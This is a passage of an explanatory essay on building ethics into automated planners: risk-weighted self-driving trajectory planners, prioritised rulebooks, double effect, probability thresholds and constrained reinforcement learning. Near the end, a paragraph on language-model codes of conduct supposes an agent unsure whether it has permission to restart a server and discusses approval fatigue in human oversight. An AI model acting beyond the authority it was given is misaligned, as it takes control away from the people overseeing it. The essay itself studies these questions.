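| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Worst-off | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other harm 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

Geisslinger suggests that many people would prefer the alternative in each case, and therefore argues for combining the principles. Combining them with equal weights selects the alternative in the first two cases. In the third, the sum still selects the certain injuries (1.25 against 1.5 at γ = 1), and a higher γ widens the gap. Some people would also choose the certain injuries, but anyone who considers that choice a fault of the worst-off principle will find the same fault in the combination.

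### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some from recordings of real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group, since most risks were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ethical planner left the automated car with about the same risk as the selfish planner and gave other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, clearly lower risks. The simulated accidents were less conclusive, because the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users. The team attributed the discrepancy to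 errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

The other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. In real traffic, a cyclist might brake or swerve when a car comes close, and a driver might learn to exploit a cautious car. The planner also accounted only for uncertainty about others' future movements and assumed that the car's sensors were right about where everyone was.

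The software is publicly available as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, and a full run takes about 48 hours on a computer that handles ten scenarios at once. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) compares the original planner with a modified version that has an improved prediction network and an added cost for trajectories whose summed risk exceeds a reference value.

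| Result over 2,000 scenarios | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the automated car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Part of that to pedestrians and cyclists | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19 per cent, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11 per cent. Wei and Wang suspect that their new term has too much weight. They also changed the prediction network when they added the term, so the figures can't confirm this.

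### Whose view of the risk?

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues assesses risk only from the automated car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict exactly where both cars will go, while the other driver knows nothing. This point about uncertainty is valid, but Tolksdorf and colleagues also say, wrongly, that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. Its harm formula assigns more harm to the lighter party and treats cyclists separately from people in cars.

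The researchers compare three risk costs. The egoistic cost measures the danger that others pose to the automated car, the altruistic cost measures the danger that the car poses to them, and the collective cost is the average of the two. Calculating the altruistic cost requires an estimate of how well other people can predict the car's movements. No good model of this exists yet, so the researchers set the uncertainty in those predictions by hand at three levels.

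The tests covered 683 scenarios, 547 at a T-junction and the rest on a highway or where lanes merge. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. In one left turn, the egoistic car turned ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. When others could predict its movements well, the collective car drove more boldly and merged into a narrow gap.

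The collective planner also had the lowest or joint lowest collective risk cost, as expected, since it was the only planner that minimised this cost. The altruistic planner performed poorly, putting its own passengers in much more danger while often protecting everyone else little better than the collective planner did. At the T-junction it covered between 46 and 51 metres on average, compared with about 52 for the other two, and it came closer to other vehicles. The other vehicles did not react in these simulations either.

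The philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the original planner on other grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argue that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The principles conflict in the example of the close and wide passes, where total risk favours one trajectory and equality favours the other.

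### Training a car on the same principles

Li and Okhrin used the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms to train a car by reinforcement learning. They weighted the three terms equally and left out responsibility. The car learns to maximize its reward while keeping its average ethical cost under a fixed limit. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from US cities and tested it on 75 others.

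For comparison, they trained selfish cars, whose cost covers only their own risk. They also trained cars without a limit, by subtracting the cost from the reward, and one car with no risk cost at all. These are the average risks in the test, with the strictest limit of 0.6 where one applied:

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish cost, subtracted from the reward | 0.164 | 0.040 |
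| Ethical cost, subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish cost, under a limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical cost, under a limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Most of the benefit to other people came from including any risk cost, even a selfish one, because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit. The further gain from the ethical cost is less certain. Under the limit of 0.6, the risk to others averaged 0.071 (standard deviation 0.074) with the ethical cost and 0.099 (standard deviation 0.070) with the selfish cost.

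The ethical car had a lower risk to itself than the selfish car, and Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. But the selfish car could have driven the same way, so it would have done at least as well if it had fully minimised its own risk. It only had to stay under the limit, and the same limit may be easier to meet when the cost leaves out everyone else. At the loosest limit, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself, at 0.025 compared with 0.031 for the ethical car.

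The checks from the previous section are also worth applying to the ordinary reward function. It gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. On these final scores alone, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked if more than 38 per cent of trips succeed and all the others end with the car hitting a pedestrian. The ethical cost therefore has to provide nearly all the incentive for caution.

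### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only as an example and did not recommend a value for the maximum acceptable risk. They want all road users to agree on these numbers. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a starting point for setting the maximum, but expect the public to demand much more of automated cars.

Geisslinger and colleagues also say that countries, cultures and even individuals may want different weights, and that users should have a choice. But if buyers set the weights, they also set the risk for cyclists who never agreed to it. Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that put their safety first, whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars. Gerdes and Thornton hope that stating priorities as costs and constraints will let programmers,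 regulators and road users discuss them openly. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to decide whom cars should save.

Geisslinger's dissertation describes a survey for this purpose, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. The survey draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness better when they don't know which position they will occupy. Respondents consider imaginary situations where they have no personal stake, and their answers narrow the range of possible weights. For example, if someone prefers the close pass in the earlier example, their preference implies that 0.0008 × w₁ is greater than 0.0020 × w₂ + 0.0065 × w₃.

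Such a survey can correct a wrong weight, but it can't fix a faulty term in the cost function. If equality is given more than half the weight of total risk based on the answers, endangering the safest person on the road will lower the planner's cost, even if every respondent would object to that.

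## Ranking rules instead of weighting them

People who take Geisslinger's survey are asked how much of one harm they would trade for another. Some people would refuse to answer because they think a car should keep clear of pedestrians first, stay in its lane second and save time third, and that no amount of saved time changes the order. Designers can build a planner on such a strict ranking, which requires far fewer weights. The ranking is difficult to apply when the outcomes of the planner's actions are uncertain.

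### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule is a formula that gives a trajectory a score of zero if the car complies fully, and a higher score for a worse violation. The order can be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules may not be ranked against each other.

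How a rule scores violations matters because a car sometimes has to break a rule. If a rule about a 45 km/h speed limit scores compliance as 0 and any violation as 1, a car that must exceed the limit for a moment has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues would instead measure the time spent above the limit, or multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. The method never rules out a trajectory completely, so the planner can always choose the least bad one.

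One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose a person is unloading a van at the edge of a narrow road. The car should keep 1.5 metres from the person, stay in its lane and keep to its schedule.

| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0 s |
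| Cross the line | 0 m | 0.6 m | 1 s |
| Wait for the person to finish | 0 m | 0 m | 20 s |

If the designers put the clearance rule first and leave the lane and schedule rules unordered, squeezing past is worse than either crossing the line or waiting. Those two options can't be compared, because each does worse than the other on one of the unordered rules, so the planner may choose either. If the designers then rank the lane rule above the schedule rule, the car waits, and with the opposite order it crosses the line.

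Censi and colleagues prove that three ways of extending a rulebook never reverse a preference that the original had settled. Designers can rank two rules that had no order, add a new rule below all the others, or merge two rules of equal rank into one score. There is no such guarantee for a new rule placed anywhere but at the bottom. A government could therefore fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers could add the rest in these three ways without undoing them.

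Merging rules brings weights back. If the lane and schedule rules have equal rank, designers can merge them into a single cost, equal to the metres over the line plus c times the seconds of delay. The car then crosses the line if c is above about 0.032 and waits if it is below. In 2019, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Designers would still have to order or weigh the roughly 17 rules in each group against each other.

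A ranking can also be wrong. In one test, a car's software suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With a single rule that scored the speed at impact, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path left more room to brake. When the researchers used a ranking that treated collisions that were the car's fault as worse than collisions that were someone else's, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed. Because the ranking is strict, the car would avoid the collision that was its fault however much faster the other crash was.

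### Why no weights can do the same

Suppose the car could save the 20 seconds of waiting by passing the person with 1.49 metres of clearance instead of 1.5, without crossing the line. Under the strict ranking, it waits. A weighted sum gives the same result only if the weight on a metre of missing clearance is more than 2,000 times the weight on a second of delay. If the car were only a millimetre too close, the ratio would have to exceed 20,000. The missing clearance can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is large enough for every case.

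No formula that gives each trajectory a single real number, however complicated, can reproduce a strict ranking of two continuous quantities. For each clearance shortfall, a trajectory with no delay must cost less than one with a second's delay, which leaves a gap between the two costs. Gaps for different shortfalls can't overlap, because every trajectory with the smaller shortfall must cost less than every trajectory with the larger one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible shortfalls. But fractions can be numbered one after another and the values of a continuous quantity can't, so there are too few fractions.

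Finite weights do work when the quantities come in steps and have limits. If the car measures clearance to the nearest centimetre and never loses more than an hour, any ratio above 360,000 is enough. Weights that large can cause the numerical problems engineers have with large penalties, so it is simpler for the planner to keep a list of scores for each trajectory. It compares trajectories by their first scores and uses the second scores only to break ties.

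Philosophers call a strict ranking lexical priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith discusses the view that causing any number of mild headaches is better than killing one innocent person. If every headache adds the same cost, a death must have an infinite cost. The cost of a death can be finite if the first headache adds 1 and each further headache adds half as much as the one before. The total then never reaches 2, so a death that costs 2 outweighs any number of headaches. But this counts the millionth person's headache as almost nothing, although it hurts as much as the first.

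In any strict ranking, lower rules matter only when options tie on the higher ones. Crossing the line and waiting both leave at least 1.5 metres, so they tie on the clearance rule. If the rule instead required the car to stay as far from people as possible, exact ties would be rare, and the lane and the schedule would almost never affect the choice. The 1.5-metre threshold therefore sets how much safety the car gives up for other aims, much as a weight would.

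### Separating the task from the ethics

Some designers use only two ranks, with ethics first and the task second. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) describe such a planner in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They object to putting ethics into the reward function because small changes to that function can have large, unpredictable effects on behaviour, and because doing so forces moral and practical aims into the same units. They also criticise an earlier planner by Kasenberg and Scheutz, which gave numerical weights to both norms and tasks and so could not guarantee that the agent would follow the norms.

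Their planner solves this problem:

maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

Here π is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and V measures how well the policy performs the task. The moral principle ρ is a test that a policy passes or fails. The planner works with the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight. For the three principles in the study, the test is a linear condition on those numbers, so standard software can find the best policy that passes.

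Each principle simplifies a theory from moral philosophy. Under divine command theory, the policy must have zero probability of entering any forbidden state. Under the theory of prima facie duties, each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance. Under virtue ethics, the agent may take an action only if a moral exemplar took the same action in the same state.

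Svegliato and colleagues tested the principles on a simulated car that chooses its route and drives at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. They measured the "price of morality", the loss in task performance compared with a car that has no ethical rules. Performance depends on travel time, so the price is roughly the extra travel time as a share of the time the trip takes without the rules.

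| Ethical rules | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also drive below the limit when there are many pedestrians | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties with a tolerance of 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties with a tolerance of 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Also imitate drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

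The second and fifth rows are identical, although one principle forbids certain states and the other copies good examples. The cautious drivers drove at the speed limit when there were few pedestrians and below it when there were many, which is also the fastest way to obey the two prohibitions. The choice of theory affected the results less than the behaviour the designers wrote into it.

Seven experts in planning and robotics then tried to make the car follow a set of moral requirements. It could never speed among many pedestrians, and it could commit a milder violation, such as speeding when there were few pedestrians, at most once per trip on average. Each expert tried once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties and penalties of the ethical framework. Every policy made with the framework met the requirements and was as fast as they allowed, while most made with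 the reward function either broke the requirements or drove more slowly than necessary. The framework also took less time, 24 minutes on average compared with 45.

Seven people is a small sample, and the exercise suited the framework. A planner with an ordinary reward function usually can't do better than choosing a fixed action for each state, and fixed actions rarely produce an average of exactly one violation. The framework can produce that average by having the car speed only some of the time.

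If no policy passes the moral test, the planner finds no solution, and Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the system. A rulebook would still select the least bad trajectory. Requiring zero probability of reaching a forbidden state is practical in these simulations only because the forbidden states are speeds, which the car controls. If the forbidden state were hitting a pedestrian, no policy that involved driving would pass.

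### Harm as a means

Some moral rules concern both a plan's outcome and how the plan achieves its goal. The best known is the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that this principle sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong.

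Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, turned the principle into a test that a computer can apply. A plan passes if it meets five conditions:

1. Every action in it is good or neutral in itself.
2. The goal includes something good.
3. The goal includes nothing bad.
4. No harm is a means to the goal.
5. The final state has more good in it than bad.

To check the fourth condition, the computer deletes a harmful effect from the plan and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer reaches its goal, the harm was a means; otherwise, it was a side effect.

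Lindner and colleagues use two versions of a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the first version, a bystander can pull a switch to send the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can push a large man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the tram. With 1 point for each survivor and −1 for each death, acting scores 4 and doing nothing scores −4 in both versions. A cost function that depends only on the final outcome must therefore treat the two versions alike, whereas double effect distinguishes between them.

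| Principle | Pull the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the best possible outcome | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do nothing that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Use no harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

If the computer deletes the death on the side track, the five people still survive, so that death is a side effect. If it deletes the man's fall onto the track, the tram kills the five, so the fall was a means. Lindner and colleagues also labelled pushing as bad in itself, but the plan would fail the fourth condition even without that label. A designer could add a penalty to the cost function for pushing people, but it would cover only pushing. A general penalty for using harm as a means would need the same deletion test, because whether a harm is a means depends on what would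 have happened without it.

The test can take a lot of computing. Suppose the goal is to make an object visible, and a lamp and a candle both light the room. Deleting the light from either one leaves the object visible, so the computer has to delete both to discover that light was a means. It may have to try every combination of places where an effect occurs, and 20 places give about a million combinations. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking double effect is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Checking for the best possible outcome is at least as hard in theory, since the computer must compare the plan with every state the agent could have reached.

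Double effect also differs from a cost function in that a plan can pass even if a much better one exists, because the fifth condition requires only that the good outweigh the bad. A planner could use double effect as a filter and then choose the lowest-cost plan that passes. But Lindner and colleagues assume that the results of every action are certain, and a strict ranking has the most trouble when they are not.

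### When every action carries some risk

Suppose the designer of a self-driving car ranks "injure nobody" above "arrive on time" and scores the first rule by the probability of an injury. Staying parked is less risky than any drive, so the car never leaves. A car already on the road would accept an hour's delay to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Two plans almost never have exactly the same probability of injury, so the lower rule almost never affects the choice.

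Moral philosophers have the same problem with absolute prohibitions. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong needs to know whether the skier is doing it on purpose, but may know only how likely that is.

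*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) uses criminal trials instead, because many absolutists would allow the shooting even if the skier meant no harm. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Courts are never completely certain of guilt. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, they can't punish anyone. If the prohibition applies only when a court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it almost never applies.

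The obvious reply is to apply the prohibition only when the probability of innocence is above some threshold, but this can permit two acts separately while forbidding them together. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and two skiers on different mountains each threaten ten people. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so each shooting is permitted. The probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. It is hard to see how two independent acts can each be right while doing both is wrong.

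Automated cars would face this problem on a large scale. Suppose a rule permits any trip with an injury risk of up to one in a million, and a company has 100,000 cars that each make ten trips a day. If every trip carries the maximum risk, the fleet injures one person a day on average without breaking the rule.

### Attempts to rescue the threshold

One way to prevent this is to apply the threshold to a whole series of actions. Huemer replies that such a rule would make almost any court system impermissible. With a limit of 1 per cent for the series, even courts that convicted only when the chance of innocence was 0.001 per cent could exceed the limit after about a thousand convictions. The company with 100,000 cars could make one trip at the maximum risk and would then have to stop.

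It is also unclear whose actions belong in the series. If a jury has to count the risks all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If jurors count only their own, an experienced juror needs stronger evidence than a new one. If each car counted only its own trips, the company could carry more passengers within the rules by buying more cars, though the total risk to pedestrians would be as high as if fewer cars made the same trips.

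A second approach limits the risk to each individual, as the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner can do. This permits a court system that is sure to punish some innocent people as long as no particular person faces a high risk. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it cost. With a limit of 10 per cent per person, the rule gives these results:

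| Tactic | Risk to each innocent person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man, who may be innocent | 10.1% | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all innocent or all combatants | 10% | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each | 10% | Permitted |

The rule forbids a 10.1 per cent chance of killing one innocent person and permits the certain death of a million.

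The principle of double effect doesn't avoid the difficulty, because applying it still depends on facts about the world. People are often more certain of their intentions than of the results of their actions, so they could perhaps obey an absolute ban on intending harm to the innocent. A planner can be even more certain, since the test by Lindner and colleagues shows exactly which effects a plan relies on. But suppose a car plans to push a cardboard box off the road, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone is asleep inside. The plan relies on pushing the box, so the designer again has to decide how small a chance is small enough.

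Huemer concludes that it is best to give up strict rankings. Every moral reason then has a finite weight, however large, and a probability p of breaking a rule counts for p times the weight of certainly breaking it. Ordinary planners already calculate expected cost this way. This avoids the paradoxes, but designers must again decide how much delay is as bad as a death.

### Ignoring tiny risks

Martin Smith tries to keep strict rankings by separating two problems. The first comes from giving a death an infinite cost. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and three medicines would cure the disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Infinity multiplied by any of these is still infinity, so all three medicines have the same expected cost and a doctor may choose any of them. A list of scores solves this because the planner can compare the expected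 number of deaths first.

The list does not solve the second problem, that any risk of death outweighs any number of headaches. Nobody would be allowed to drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend if the trip had a one in 10 million chance of killing someone. Martin Smith therefore lets the decision-maker ignore outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, such as one in 5 million. The planner removes those outcomes, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compares the lists as before. The drive is then permissible, but deliberately causing a death to prevent headaches is still wrong.

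Ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold works only if the planner describes outcomes in the right way. Suppose a unit of choice is one pill from a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, of which one is poison and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking the poison is below the threshold, so the planner ignores it. But each of the other pills is just as unlikely to be picked. If the planner lists a separate outcome for each pill, it ignores all of them and has nothing left to compare. Martin Smith warns that this could make the method fail, and proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead, whatever their probability.

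A car's software could make the same mistake less visibly. A one in a million chance of a collision is above a threshold of one in 5 million. But if the software divides the collision into 100 equally likely outcomes according to the point of impact, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and the software ignores them all. Designers who use a threshold need to apply it to the total probability of a collision.

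The rankings that engineers have tested mostly put rules at the top that the agent can be sure of obeying, such as keeping 1.5 metres away or not speeding, instead of rules about probabilities. These rules are proxies for safety, so the agent can obey them and still hurt someone. They do let the agent act, but whoever chooses the distance or the speed has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Rankings in words

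Developers of language models also use strict rankings, but write them as instructions in ordinary language. One example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft that Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is intended to guide model development from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links it to growing industry concern about controlling future AI.

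A planner with a rulebook always follows its ranking, because its program compares scores on the top rule before comparing scores on the others. A language model has no program that enforces a ranking, so its developers can train it to follow the written order but must then test whether it does.

Risk also remains a problem. Suppose an agent repairing a database is 99 per cent sure that it has permission to restart a server. If any chance of exceeding its authority outweighs the task, it must stop. Unlike the courts and the car, it can often ask someone with authority and wait a few minutes for the answer, which makes zero tolerance much more practical. But an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day could ask so often that people approve its requests without reading them, much as pilots near San Francisco switched off a warning system that gave too many needless alerts.

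## Setting limits instead of weights

A strict ranking never trades a higher rule for a lower one, but many requirements allow occasional failures. For example, a robot might have to stay out of a hazard 99 per cent of the time. A designer can set that figure as a limit and let an algorithm find the penalty weight that achieves it, instead of guessing the weight. But because the limit applies to an average, it can still allow trips into the hazard that the designer wanted to prevent.

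### Searching for three weights

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal in a small arena, as a step towards computer-controlled characters for video games. The agent also had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and avoid an empty battery 99 per cent of the time. The usual approach subtracts a penalty for each failure:

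R′ = R − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (battery empty)

R rewards progress and arrival. Each bracket is 1 while the agent breaks that requirement and 0 otherwise. Roy tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale, and trained an agent for every combination.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
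|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and battery | 343 | 0 |

All seven agents in the first search met the marker requirement, because looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal. But lava is often in the way, so the agent walked through it when lava's weight was too low and neglected the goal when the weight was too high.

Some weights might still work, despite the result in the last row. A finer grid might have found them, and the agents trained for only three million steps, whereas Roy later trained agents with five requirements for ten million. But a designer on a real project would have stopped searching long before completing 343 runs.

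### Weights that adjust themselves

Roy replaced the weighted sum with a constrained Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process with one or more extra cost functions, each with a limit on its expected total:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

Here π is the agent's policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_k is the expected total of the kth cost, and d_k is the limit on that cost. Once the agent meets a limit, it gains nothing by reducing that cost further, so it can focus on the task.

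Because the extra costs can be any functions, designers sometimes have to train an agent without limits first to find out what values are typical. Roy avoided this by using costs that are 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The limit is then a frequency, such as 0.01 for contact with lava.

The algorithm gives each limit a penalty weight called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It trains the agent for a while on the reward minus the weighted costs, measures how often the agent breaks each requirement, and updates each weight:

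λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

The step size, η, sets how fast the weight changes. If η is 10 and the agent spends 5 per cent of its time in lava against a limit of 1 per cent, the weight rises by 0.4. If the agent later spends only 0.5 per cent of its time there, the weight falls by 0.05. The weight can't drop below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for standing in lava.

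This rule caused trouble when the agent took a long time to meet a limit. In an extreme test, Roy forbade the agent to touch the ground, which is impossible, and the weight kept growing until training collapsed. Roy therefore made the weights shares of a fixed total, so that one could still dominate but none could grow indefinitely.

With this change, the agent could do the task under any single requirement. With five at once, it met them all but never learned to reach the goal. Roy solved this by adding a limit that required the agent to reach the goal on 99 per cent of trips, and letting the weight on that limit also boost the main reward. The agent then met every requirement. In a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, it met four requirements and the arrival limit, but training took up to 50 million steps. These experiments first appeared in *Direct Behavior Specification via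 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compare the two approaches on a much smaller problem. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of 70. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54 per cent, and the next weight up, 2.15, gave 75 or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a self-adjusting weight, 15 of them hit the target. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a good fixed weight. But a poor fixed weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size usually just slows the search for the right answer.

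They also argue that limits make developers more accountable. A developer who lowers a penalty weight appears to be doing routine tuning, even if the change lets a product break a safety requirement more often. If the developer instead raises a limit from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, anyone can see what changed.

### Learned weights on the road

Roy's co-author Roger Girgis and colleagues later used the same approach to train a driving model in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026). They started with a vision-language model that had learned from recorded drives. They set limits so that the car would avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99 per cent of scenes. The table gives results for difficult real scenes. The benchmark gives an overall score of zero to any scene in which the car breaks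 a basic rule.

| Training | On drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Fixed weights chosen by hand | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Reward of zero for any violation | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Self-adjusting weights | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

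Both sets of fixed weights made the car cover more ground and break more rules than before training. The self-adjusting weights did the opposite, but even with them the car left the drivable area in 7 per cent of these scenes, seven times the limit, and in 17 per cent of a second, synthetic set. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can meet a limit in training and still break it in new situations.

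The training method also interfered with the weights. It scores each sampled drive relative to others in the same group and divides by the spread of their total scores. Raising the weight on one requirement changes that spread, which changes the effect of every other weight. When Girgis and colleagues trained the car this way, the weight for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car still fell short of the compliance target. Scaling each term separately before adding them raised compliance from 88.7 to 92.8 per cent.

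### Quadratic and exact penalties

Engineers can also keep the weight fixed and penalise only the amount by which a trajectory exceeds a limit. Whether this works depends on the shape of the penalty.

Suppose a delivery drone should land with at least 20 per cent of its charge, and each percentage point it uses beyond that saves 2 cents' worth of time. With a quadratic penalty, the cost of a shortfall of s points is:

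J = −2s + w × s²

This is lowest when s is 1/w. The drone lands one point short with a weight of 1, 0.1 points short with a weight of 10, and 0.01 points short with a weight of 100. The shortfall never reaches zero, because squaring a small enough shortfall makes its penalty less than the saving of 2 cents a point. A designer who knows this can set the target at 21 per cent with a weight of 1, so that the drone lands with 20 per cent.

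With a penalty in proportion to the shortfall, the cost is:

J = −2s + w × s

With any weight above 2, the penalty for a shortfall exceeds the saving, so the drone lands with at least 20 per cent charge. With a weight below 2, it drains the battery as far as it can. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight gives the same result as a hard limit. The critical weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, which here is the 2 cents the drone would save if the limit were one percentage point lower.

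*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this result for learning agents. Its theorem holds even when the weight equals the largest multiplier, but a higher weight is safer, because at a weight of exactly 2 the drone neither gains nor loses by draining its battery. According to *CSPO* (2026), quadratic penalties generally need an infinite weight to match a hard limit, and only certain penalties with a kink at the limit can match it with a finite weight. It adds that large weights can make training noisy and the agent too cautious. The industrial controllers in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* use a penalty with such a kink.

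The designer still has to know roughly how large the multiplier is. If a headwind raises the saving to 5 cents a point, a weight of 3 no longer protects the battery. A self-adjusting weight would increase in response, but only after some flights had landed with too little charge.

### Limits on each trip and limits on average

Suppose a planner can choose among three routes:

| Route | Cost | Risk |
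|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

If the planner adds the cost to w times the risk, the totals are 10w for A, 6 + 6w for B and 10 for C. At a weight of 1, A and C total 10 and B totals 12. At lower weights A has a lower total than B, and at higher weights C does. The planner therefore never selects B at any weight, just as it never selected the third drone route in the first section at any injury penalty. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth set of options that forms a quarter circle. Below a weight of 1, the option with the best weighted sum is the one that ignores the limit completely, and above 1 it is the one that sacrifices the most performance.

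A risk limit of 6 on every trip rules out A, and B then has a lower cost than C. An exact penalty on risk above 6 also selects B if the penalty's weight is above 1.5. The weighted sum fails because it penalises all the risk, including the part the limit allows.

With a limit of 6 on the average risk, the planner can instead use A on 60 per cent of trips and C on the other 40 per cent, and never use B. The average risk is then 6 and the average cost is only 4, but each trip on A carries a risk of 10.

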